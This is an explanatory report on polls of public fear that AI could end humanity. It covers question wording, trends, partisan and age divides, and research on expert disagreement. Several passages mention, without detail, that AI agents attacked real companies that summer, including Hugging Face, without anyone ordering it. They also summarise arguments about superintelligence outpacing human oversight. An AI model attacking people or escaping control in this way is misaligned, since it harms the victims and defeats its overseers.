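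## What surveys find and how wording changes the answer

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, eight days after Coxon resigned. Earlier in the year, Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll for The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The pollsters asked different questions, and much of the gap would probably have appeared even if both polls had taken place on the same day. The two figures are therefore not good evidence that the share of frightened Americans more than doubled over the summer.

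The table lists five recent American polls. The 63% comes from a Politico poll detailed in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the CBS result comes from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The table also includes the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 and a Yahoo/YouGov poll from the previous autumn.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | Result |
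|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Adults | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity someday | 53% likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
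| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Americans | Whether they worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most do |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |

Each of these polls used a different question. The CBS question covers any case of AI acting on its own to harm someone, even by emptying one person's bank account, so it isn't about extinction. The Yahoo and Argument questions look alike, but "destroy humanity" is vaguer than "go extinct" and could include a future in which people survive but machines run everything. The Argument also left out adults who aren't registered to vote, though that alone is unlikely to explain a 26-point gap.

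### One question, four headlines

A headline about the Politico poll could report very different levels of concern, depending on which answers the writer counted. In the poll, 17% of respondents said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, 26% moderate and 15% small. The remaining 22% presumably saw no risk or weren't sure.

| Claim about the Politico poll | Share of respondents |
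|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% |
| The risk is at least significant | 37% |
| The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| There is at least a small risk | 78% |

All four numbers are accurate. The choice of cut-off changes the result by 61 percentage points, compared with the poll's margin of error of 2.2 points. The 63% that Common Dreams reported is, by coincidence, also the share who did *not* call the risk significant or almost certain, so another newspaper could have used the same figure to reassure its readers.

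Journalists also changed the verbs. People in the Politico poll rated a risk, and Common Dreams reported that they "fear" it. Voters in The Argument's poll said extinction was likely, and the title of Jain's piece says they think AI "could" end humanity, which is a much weaker belief. (The 25% in that title is the share who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.)

Labels such as "moderate" don't correspond to any particular probability either. A respondent who believes there is a 5% chance that AI will cause extinction, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could reasonably tick "small" because the probability is low, or "significant" because a 1-in-20 chance of everybody dying is a terrible risk. Only "almost certain" has a fairly clear meaning, and the 17% who chose it are far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10%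 made headlines around the world. Some of them may believe extinction is almost certain, but others may have picked the strongest answer to show that they were alarmed.

### Concern is not an estimate of likelihood

Many polls ask how concerned people are instead of asking for a probability. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that surveyed American opinion on AI, pointed out that people can understand "concerned" in several ways. They might be reporting how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Almost everyone would find extinction concerning in the second sense.

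In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens how likely they thought nine possible causes of human extinction were, and how concerned they were about each. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. Presumably many believers expect God to end the world but don't dread it. For AI the two figures were close, with 44% calling it likely and 46% concerned, so the choice between "likely" and "concerned" may matter less here than one would expect.

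Questions about everyday worry get different answers again. In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried, day to day, about AI's negative effects on their own lives and on society. It estimated that 72% of the public worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. People can sincerely tell a pollster that they are concerned about human extinction even if they rarely think about it or had never thought about it before the survey.

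A time limit makes a large difference to estimates of likelihood. YouGov's question had no deadline, so its 44% could include people thinking of the distant future. When Rethink Priorities set a deadline, 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The deadline probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because the answer scales also differed. Most of YouGov's 44% answered "somewhat likely", and some of them might have chosen "slightly likely" on the Rethink Priorities scale, which would have left them out of the 22%.

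Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their real opinions, perhaps for fear of sounding unhinged. It asked them to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. Some believers may have kept quiet, or people may overestimate how pessimistic others are, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

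### What changes when pollsters reword a question

YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults on 3 April 2023 and asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics complained that the survey had led people towards expressing concern. It had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had then mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" in a question about pausing AI development.

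YouGov ran the April survey of 1,000 citizens as a retest. It moved the question about a pause to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. It began with human extinction in general, then listed AI with eight other causes and let people say that extinction from a given cause was impossible before asking how concerned they were. Ten percent said AI could not cause extinction. The share concerned that it could was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

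This supports the original figure, but some of the changes may still have mattered. Removing the alarming introduction should have lowered concern, while opening with several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

The retest did clearly show that naming a danger can raise concern. Before seeing the list, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Nuclear war is only one way humanity could end, so logically nobody should be more concerned about it than about all the ways together. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more probable than a general one that includes it. Any poll that describes an AI catastrophe before asking about it raises reported concern somewhat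 in the same way.

Naming AI in the question may make little difference to how many people say they are concerned. In *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey that ran from 18 February to 1 March, YouGov asked whether "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were concerned. When it asked about AI by name a month later, 45% were, a difference small enough to be chance. Perhaps most people thought of AI anyway, or perhaps much of the concern is about technology in general.

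YouGov's cleanest wording experiment was on a different subject, the six-month pause in AI development that the open letter had called for. YouGov's first survey on the pause presented only the warning from the letter's signatories and found 69% support. In a retest within about a week, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the warning only, and 60% with both the warning and the critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, too few to detect a five-point difference reliably. Support for the warning-only version was 8 points lower than in the first survey, a gap twice as large as the biggest difference between versions in the retest.

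How a pollster describes AI may matter more. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did when it asked without that phrase. It is easier to see a computer that thinks for itself as a threat than a program that helps with homework, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, so the difference can't be attributed to the description alone.

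Results also depend on how easily people can say "I don't know". In YouGov's online survey from spring 2026, 18% said they weren't sure how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only about 2% gave no opinion on the question about human survival. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac normally uses live interviewers who call landlines and mobile phones, as it did in May (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). People on the phone will often choose a side when the interviewer doesn't offer "not sure" as an answer.

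If YouGov's undecided respondents had all chosen a side and split the same way as everyone else, the share who were concerned would have risen from 45% to about 54%. That would account for about 9 of the 28 points between YouGov's spring figure and Quinnipiac's 73%. The rest could come from the September news or from Quinnipiac's softer wording. A person needs to believe much less to worry that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than to worry that it "will cause the end" of the human race.

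### When AI competes with other dangers

AI looks much less alarming when people compare it with something else. In YouGov's retest it ranked fifth of the nine causes by concern:

| Possible cause of human extinction | At least somewhat concerned (April 2023) |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| A pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
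| An asteroid | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% |

The last row shows that a quarter of American citizens said they were at least somewhat concerned about aliens wiping out humanity. Ten percent expressed that level of concern about all nine causes. People can easily agree that they are "somewhat concerned," which matters when reading any poll about concern.

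When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. AI ranked last of the five specific causes offered, behind pandemics at 8%. Rethink Priorities designed the survey partly to replicate YouGov's results and ran it within two weeks of the retest, so the 46% and 4% figures describe much the same public at almost the same time.

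YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) falls in between because it let 1,128 citizens choose up to three likely causes from a list. Of these, 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Only 2% chose an alien invasion, which suggests that having to choose removes most of the agreement that people give without much thought.

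Part of the rise from 4% in 2023 to 16% in 2025 comes from letting respondents name up to three causes, which raises the percentage for every cause. The percentages in the 2025 survey add up to about 208 without the "don't know" answers, so the average respondent made roughly two choices, and AI received about 8% of all choices. That is still double 4%, and it may reflect a real rise. But second and third choices aren't equivalent to first ones, and the two surveys listed different dangers, such as the bees dying out, which got 11% in 2025.

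Rankings don't show how likely respondents think each risk is. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of extinction from nuclear war and a 29% chance of extinction from AI would choose nuclear war and count among the 96% who didn't pick AI. The 4% figure therefore shows that few people in 2023 considered AI the most likely cause of extinction, but it doesn't show that nearly everyone else thought AI was safe. Both rankings also predate the attack on Hugging Face.

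Fewer people worry about extinction than about other dangers of AI. In the spring 2026 survey, YouGov asked about 15 other possible results of AI. Fake video and audio worried the most people, with 81% at least somewhat concerned. The figures were 80% for a decline in human oversight, 76% for the loss of jobs and 72% for the creation of harmful weapons. The lowest figure was 65%, for the reinforcement of society's biases, which was still 20 points above extinction. People answered the extinction question last, after the list of harms and questions about conscious machines and the use of deadly force. Those earlier questions may have made people more pessimistic, but they don't seem to have affected the result much.

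### Misuse or machines that act alone

Respondents in these surveys may be picturing quite different disasters. In a Quinnipiac poll, one of the few to ask about this directly, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% had no opinion.

The result is striking so soon after the summer's attacks by AI agents and Coxon's warning. It makes sense, though, because people have long experience of criminals, terrorists and hostile governments and almost none of software that acts against instructions. Believing in misuse also requires fewer assumptions, only that AI is powerful and that some people are bad.

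The question forced a choice, so the 52% may also see a danger from autonomous AI. The CBS poll, which didn't make people choose, found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own. "Harm to humanity" covers much more than extinction, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of fraud or fake videos.

Answers to the two Quinnipiac questions show that worrying about human survival does not necessarily mean accepting the argument about uncontrollable machines. 73% of Americans were concerned about survival, but only 33% considered autonomous agents the greater danger. Even if everyone in that 33% was also concerned about survival, at least 40% of Americans were concerned without holding that view.

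### Separating trends from noise

Changes in opinion can only be judged safely by comparing answers to the same question over time. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare because most surveys are snapshots. YouGov's question about the end of the human race comes closest to a series on extinction. After the two polls of April 2023, YouGov asked it again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey with the same wording, and the spring 2026 survey extends the series.

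| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 45% |

The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.8 points. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is larger, about 5.4 points (3.8 times the square root of two). The 3-point drop during 2023 could therefore be due to chance, even with that year's larger samples. The drop to 36% and the recovery to 45% are harder to attribute to chance. Either worry fell in 2024 and then returned, or the late 2024 survey differed in some way, such as in the questions asked beforehand.

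The share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was almost exactly the same in spring 2026 (last row) as in spring 2023 (first row), even though AI systems improved greatly in those three years and hundreds of millions of people started using them.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) has a longer and better series on a broader question, whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said so was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump coincided with both the arrival of ChatGPT and the first wave of warnings about extinction, so the series can't show which of them caused it. Concern kept rising among adults under 30 even after the overall share levelled off.

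Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Pew's figure rose by only 2 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys. Both results can be right because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026, and people can grow more pessimistic without leaving it. On a more specific question, Pew found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

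### How far the September news moved opinion

The September news made no visible difference in Quinnipiac's polling. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life was 55% in March and 53% at the end of September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction. People could still have become more afraid of a catastrophe without changing their minds about AI's effect on daily life.

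In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI, and in September it found that 73% were concerned about AI's threat to human survival. These results don't show a 7-point fall, because the March question was about AI in general. The Politico figure can't show a rise either. That poll took place within a week of Coxon's post, but there is no earlier result for the same question.

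There are signs that concern about extinction itself has risen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September, found that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed. The two figures are three years apart, though, so some or all of the increase could have come before Coxon resigned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, also suggests a rise.

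The news probably raised concern about extinction modestly and unevenly among a public that was already wary of AI. These numbers don't support claims that it turned Americans against AI or convinced a majority that they were going to die. It's also too early to know whether any increase in concern will last.

In Britain, the 2023 warnings about AI seem to have changed which danger people would name without making more of them expect a disaster. Shortly after the Center for AI Safety's statement, YouGov found that the share of Britons naming AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by 10 points in a year, but the share expecting an extinction event in their lifetime had stayed at around 10%. In the United States, concern was slightly lower in YouGov's November 2023 poll than in its April poll, even though Hinton had left Google and the statement had been published in between.

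### Other countries

Britain has the most comparable surveys. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, taken in a December before Coxon's warning, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Quinnipiac's figure was 73%, for a similarly worded question that also used "could". Fewer Britons were *very* concerned, 29% compared with 38% of Americans. That gap may have nothing to do with nationality, because the Americans answered during a month of alarming news and probably spoke to a live interviewer.

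Britons also rank the dangers much as Americans do. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 55% chose nuclear war as a top threat to human survival, 38% climate change and 29% pandemics. The American figures two years later were 55%, 34% and 26%. British researchers also asked people to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next century, without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, which is more impressive than it looks because they had to think of it themselves, but 58% mentioned climate change.

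YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* came out in the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, when the news was full of warnings about human extinction. Asked about AI, 18% of Britons thought first of the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of its effect on everyday life, such as jobs. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* again followed a week of warnings. Its title suggests that worry had grown, though it refers to AI's impact in general.

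Attitudes to AI can be very different outside the English-speaking countries, so American percentages are a poor guide to world opinion. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Because the question is about daily life, these figures don't show how many people in each country think future AI could kill them.

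## Who worries and how opinion divides

YouGov found that the share of American liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Most polls include only a few hundred people from each group, so the 3-point gap in 2023 could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point gap in 2026 is unlikely to be.

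Other American polls from that September also found Democrats more worried than Republicans. When YouGov asked about the risks of AI in general, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

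### When the gap opened

A year earlier, in June 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited (51% and 50%), according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025).

Pew's question is about daily life, though, while YouGov's is about the end of the human race. Someone who fears extinction but likes using a chatbot might give Pew the middle answer, and someone who is just tired of AI-generated pictures might say "more concerned".

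The trends in the Pew and YouGov series agree better than the levels do. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, the Republican figure had fallen to 50% and the Democratic figure had risen to 51%. YouGov's figures moved the same way over a longer period, from a conservative lead of 3 points to a liberal lead of 17. Pew may have run its 2025 survey just as Democrats were becoming more concerned than Republicans.

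| Date | Opinion | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| 2023 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 46% of Democrats | 59% of Republicans |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 51% of Democrats | 50% of Republicans |
| February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% of Democrats | 37% of Republicans |
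| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

Pew's article on its June 2026 survey gives results by age but not by party, so it can't show whether Democrats have since become more concerned than Republicans on the question about daily life. The most useful clue to when the party gap appeared is the YouGov survey from February and March 2026, which found Democrats 9 points more concerned than Republicans that a technology would end the human race. The question didn't name AI, but the result suggests that some of the gap existed months before the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation.

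### Whether politicians caused it

Few people have time to work out for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control, but many know which politicians they trust and can adopt their opinions. Political scientists call the signal that followers take from a politician an elite cue. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely tend to adopt the shared view when leaders of both parties agree, and split most sharply when the leaders disagree, because they hear the cues and know which ones to reject.

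This could plausibly have happened with AI. Within a week of Coxon's post, Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, while Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for senators on the danger. That gave Republicans who heard both a reason to discount the warning and Democrats who disliked Trump a reason to take it more seriously. On this account, if Trump had said nothing, conservatives' concern might have risen along with liberals'.

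But Trump's posts came too late to have caused the gap that YouGov found in the spring. He had sent earlier signals, such as a December 2025 executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. Even those can't explain why the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden was president.

Republican voters have also ignored some of their leaders' positions on AI. Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, then surveyed almost 6,200 people for a January 2026 report. It described a candidate for Congress to each person, varying the party and position on AI at random. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, his supporters reacted badly to Republican candidates who wanted to block state rules. In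 the states where he had done worst, his supporters favoured such candidates. The institute itself opposes blocking state rules, and people are poor judges of how they will vote, but random assignment makes the comparison worth taking seriously.

One likely reason is that Republicans were getting mixed signals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That October, Steve Bannon and former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and Bannon shared a stage with Sanders the week of Trump's posts. Such alliances make it harder for loyal Republicans and Democrats to tell which position their party expects them to take.

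Neither party is clearly more trusted to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. A New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small edge among voters (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

### Other explanations for the gap

Democrats may worry more about AI because of who runs the government, regardless of what Trump says about it. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. A person who thinks AI is dangerous without competent government supervision can reasonably worry more after an election brings in a government they don't trust, without taking a cue from anyone.

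This would also help explain why Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in Pew's surveys under Biden, by about 15 points in 2021 according to Tech Brew (2025). It doesn't explain why Democrats' concern was already rising in those years. Disapproval of Trump's record on AI also extends well beyond his usual opponents, to 67% of adults according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

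Distrust of technology companies probably explains part of the gap between liberals and conservatives, but it is common on both sides. When the Institute for Family Studies showed voters an unattributed passage by the Republican senator Josh Hawley, which said AI was working "against the working man", 44% agreed. For distrust to explain the gap, it would need to have grown faster among liberals, perhaps because several technology executives moved closer to Trump after the 2024 election. The YouGov survey of early 2026 found that Democrats were much more concerned than Republicans about technology's effect on economic inequality (70% against 44%) and on the environment (75% against 39%). That fits a general suspicion of big business on the left, but one survey can't show that the suspicion has grown.

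Competition with China explains disagreement about how fast to develop AI better than it explains disagreement about extinction risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that Trump voters in particular prioritize staying ahead of other countries. Someone who thinks slowing down would give China the lead has a reason to oppose it even if the danger is real. They might also come to doubt the danger because they dislike the remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found this pattern with climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014), where Republicans were more willing to accept the science when the proposed remedy was free-market than when it was regulation. The same experiment would be easy to run with AI.

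Changes in who uses AI can explain very little of the rise in liberals' concern. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. If liberals had taken up AI faster than conservatives, their concern might have risen faster. But even if using AI caused the whole 26-point difference, nearly three-quarters of liberals would have had to go from never using it to using it at least somewhat often to produce a 19-point rise. The growth in AI use between 2023 and spring 2026 also didn't raise concern nationally.

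The most likely explanation is that Democrats' distrust of the administration and their dislike of Trump's message both contributed to a shift that had begun earlier. The two causes are hard to separate because they affect mostly the same people. An experiment could separate them by showing everyone the same warning about AI and telling a randomly chosen half that Trump rejects it. If only that half divided along party lines, being told Trump's view would be responsible for the division.

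### Young adults catch up

Age differences have changed even more than party differences. The table shows the share of each age group that told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |

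The figure rose by 16 points in two years among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among people aged 50 to 64. These changes partly offset each other, which helps explain why the national figure has barely moved since 2023. Over the five years, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

Concern about jobs is more likely to be the main reason than fear of extinction. The share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In an Axios-Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, 42% of Generation Z thought AI would harm their own job opportunities. Pew finished its 2026 survey on 28 June, before the summer's attacks by AI agents came to light, so the attacks can't have affected its results.

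Whether younger or older people worry more about AI depends on the risk in question. In YouGov's first survey of April 2023, younger people were already more worried about extinction. Pew found that year that older people were much warier than younger ones of AI in daily life. Older Americans seem to have disliked AI's arrival in their everyday lives without being especially afraid that it would kill them.

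### How little demographics explain

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, from low-quality content and job losses to superintelligence and people surrendering control to machines. Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that people who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others. This made it reasonable to average each person's answers into a single score.

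The study then tested how well 12 traits, including age, gender, education, income, religion, politics and knowledge of AI, predicted that score. Together they explained 8% of the variation between people. Using all 12 to guess someone's level of concern would make the typical error only about 4% smaller than guessing without them. The 8% is also slightly inflated, because 12 traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% by chance in a sample of this size.

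Only two traits had a noticeable effect of their own. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who described themselves as more spiritual were slightly more concerned than others. Religiosity made no clear difference.

Politics didn't predict the overall score either. The study used three overlapping measures of conservatism in the same calculation, which can make each one look unimportant even when politics matters. But it also compared conservatism with each of the 16 worries separately, and found only two links. More conservative people were slightly less worried about inequality and about bias and discrimination. They were about as worried as everyone else about superintelligence. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicised.

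The finding may already be out of date on politics, but it conflicts less with the September 2026 polls than it seems to. Sixty-one percent of liberals and 44% of conservatives said they were worried about extinction. If the two groups are equally large, that gap accounts for only about 3% of the variation in who is concerned. A party gap can matter a great deal in Congress even when it is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

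Surveys differ on whether people who know more about AI worry more about it. Clearer Thinking found no connection, although only 10 of its participants called themselves experts. In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs reported, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. The questions may account for some of the difference, since Clearer Thinking averaged answers about 16 worries and the other survey asked only about extinction. Having worked in technology made almost no difference in YouGov's early 2026 survey, where 43% of people who had ever done so were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

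It is also unclear whether reading about AI frightens people or frightened people read more about it. Gender differences are a reason not to assume that using AI causes worry. In a 2025 YouGov survey, men used AI more than women for many purposes (19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help with coding), but women were more concerned in the Clearer Thinking study.

### Where the arguments diverge

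Age, gender and party leave much of the divide in opinion unexplained, so it makes sense to look at people's reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) draws these reasons from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The host interviews researchers, executives and critics of AI for hours at a time.

Their method breaks each opinion into a conclusion and the premises that support it. Two AI models extract the premises separately, and a third compares the two versions and produces a final one. The models also fill in premises that a speaker takes for granted, which more than three-quarters of the arguments needed. The method then pairs every optimistic argument about a subject with every pessimistic one to find premises that can't both be true.

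Some disagreements depend on others. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Settling that would also settle four of their other disagreements, so the researchers count it as a root disagreement and the four as its consequences. The table shows the subjects of the root disagreements about extinction and how common each kind of premise was in the arguments.

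| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | A personal AI assistant would block manipulation by other AI systems | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | No complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
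| Definition | What counts as keeping a superintelligence under control | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about cause and effect or what will happen. Speakers disagreed about values less often than one would expect from how often they relied on values in their arguments. Optimists tended to argue that AI is a designed product without the drives that would make it dangerous, or that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Pessimists tended to argue that a superintelligence's goals would have no place for humans, or that the technology was advancing faster than human oversight. Koçak and colleagues sum this up as a dispute over whether AI is something its makers can anticipate and control or a process that exceeds their foresight.

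They also contradicted each other more directly than people arguing about other subjects did. The models classified 82% of the opposing pairs about extinction as having incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships.

The biggest limitation is that podcast guests are not the public. A guest with three hours to fill will lay out a chain of premises, while a poll respondent may never have thought about the subject. Another limitation is that AI models did most of the analysis, including writing the summaries from which they extracted the arguments. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against those summaries, using the same 30 they had used to find faults in an earlier version. The result is more believable because a separate project, in which opposing experts argued for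 months but hardly changed their minds, also found that they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes.

If the dispute is mainly about forecasts, new evidence could in principle narrow it, but Koçak and colleagues worry that the dispute may instead harden into a conflict of identity. The party gap is a reason to share that worry. Being a liberal has no bearing on whether superintelligence will arrive gradually, so when people's forecasts start to match their party, they are probably relying on something other than the evidence about AI.

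### Disagreements about what AI is

Anthis and colleagues looked for the ideas people use to make sense of AI before they reach conclusions about its risks. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles, published between January 2018 and June 2024, and nearly 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers labelled each group. The "existential risk" group, for example, included "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out". They then discussed such topics with 44 people who work in AI, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023.

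They found three main debates. One is about how AI works, with views ranging from engineers writing explicit rules to abilities emerging from training on huge amounts of data. Another is about whether an AI system is a tool or something more like a mind. The third is about whether to speed up AI development or slow it down.

A person's answers to the first two questions could easily affect how they hear a warning about extinction. One interviewee had served on an AI ethics committee that broke up in stalemate, partly because other members were frustrated that they couldn't treat AI as a moral agent. He thought an AI system was "just doing as it was told" and the blame belonged to whoever gave the order. Someone who agrees with him may find talk of a machine with its own goals confused, but still worry a great deal about dictators and criminals using AI. Loss of control will be easier to imagine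 for someone who thinks AI grows out of its training in ways its makers don't fully understand. Koçak and colleagues found a very similar divide among podcast guests.

People can agree that extinction would be terrible and still disagree about how much delay, lost income or advantage to China they would accept to make it less likely. This could explain why the two studies seem to differ about values, since Anthis and colleagues treat the morality of speeding up or slowing down as a central debate. Some interviewees avoided weighing these trade-offs by denying that AI involved any. Others accepted that there were trade-offs but consistently said somebody else should make them.

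Anthis and colleagues aimed to develop a theory rather than test one, so they don't estimate how many people hold each view. One researcher interpreted all the interviews, and 77% of the interviewees who gave their details were men. The last interviews took place in 2023, three years before AI agents attacked real companies. An attack that nobody ordered is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a tool that does what it is told.

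## From worry to policy preferences and action

People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction and still give other issues higher priority. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain reported that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI, or about nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

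An issue's salience is how high it ranks among the things a person cares or votes about. Politicians have good reason to watch it, because they won't lose an election over an opinion that nobody votes on. Lobbyists benefit when salience is low. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that businesses usually get the rules they want while voters aren't paying attention, and have a much harder time once voters are.

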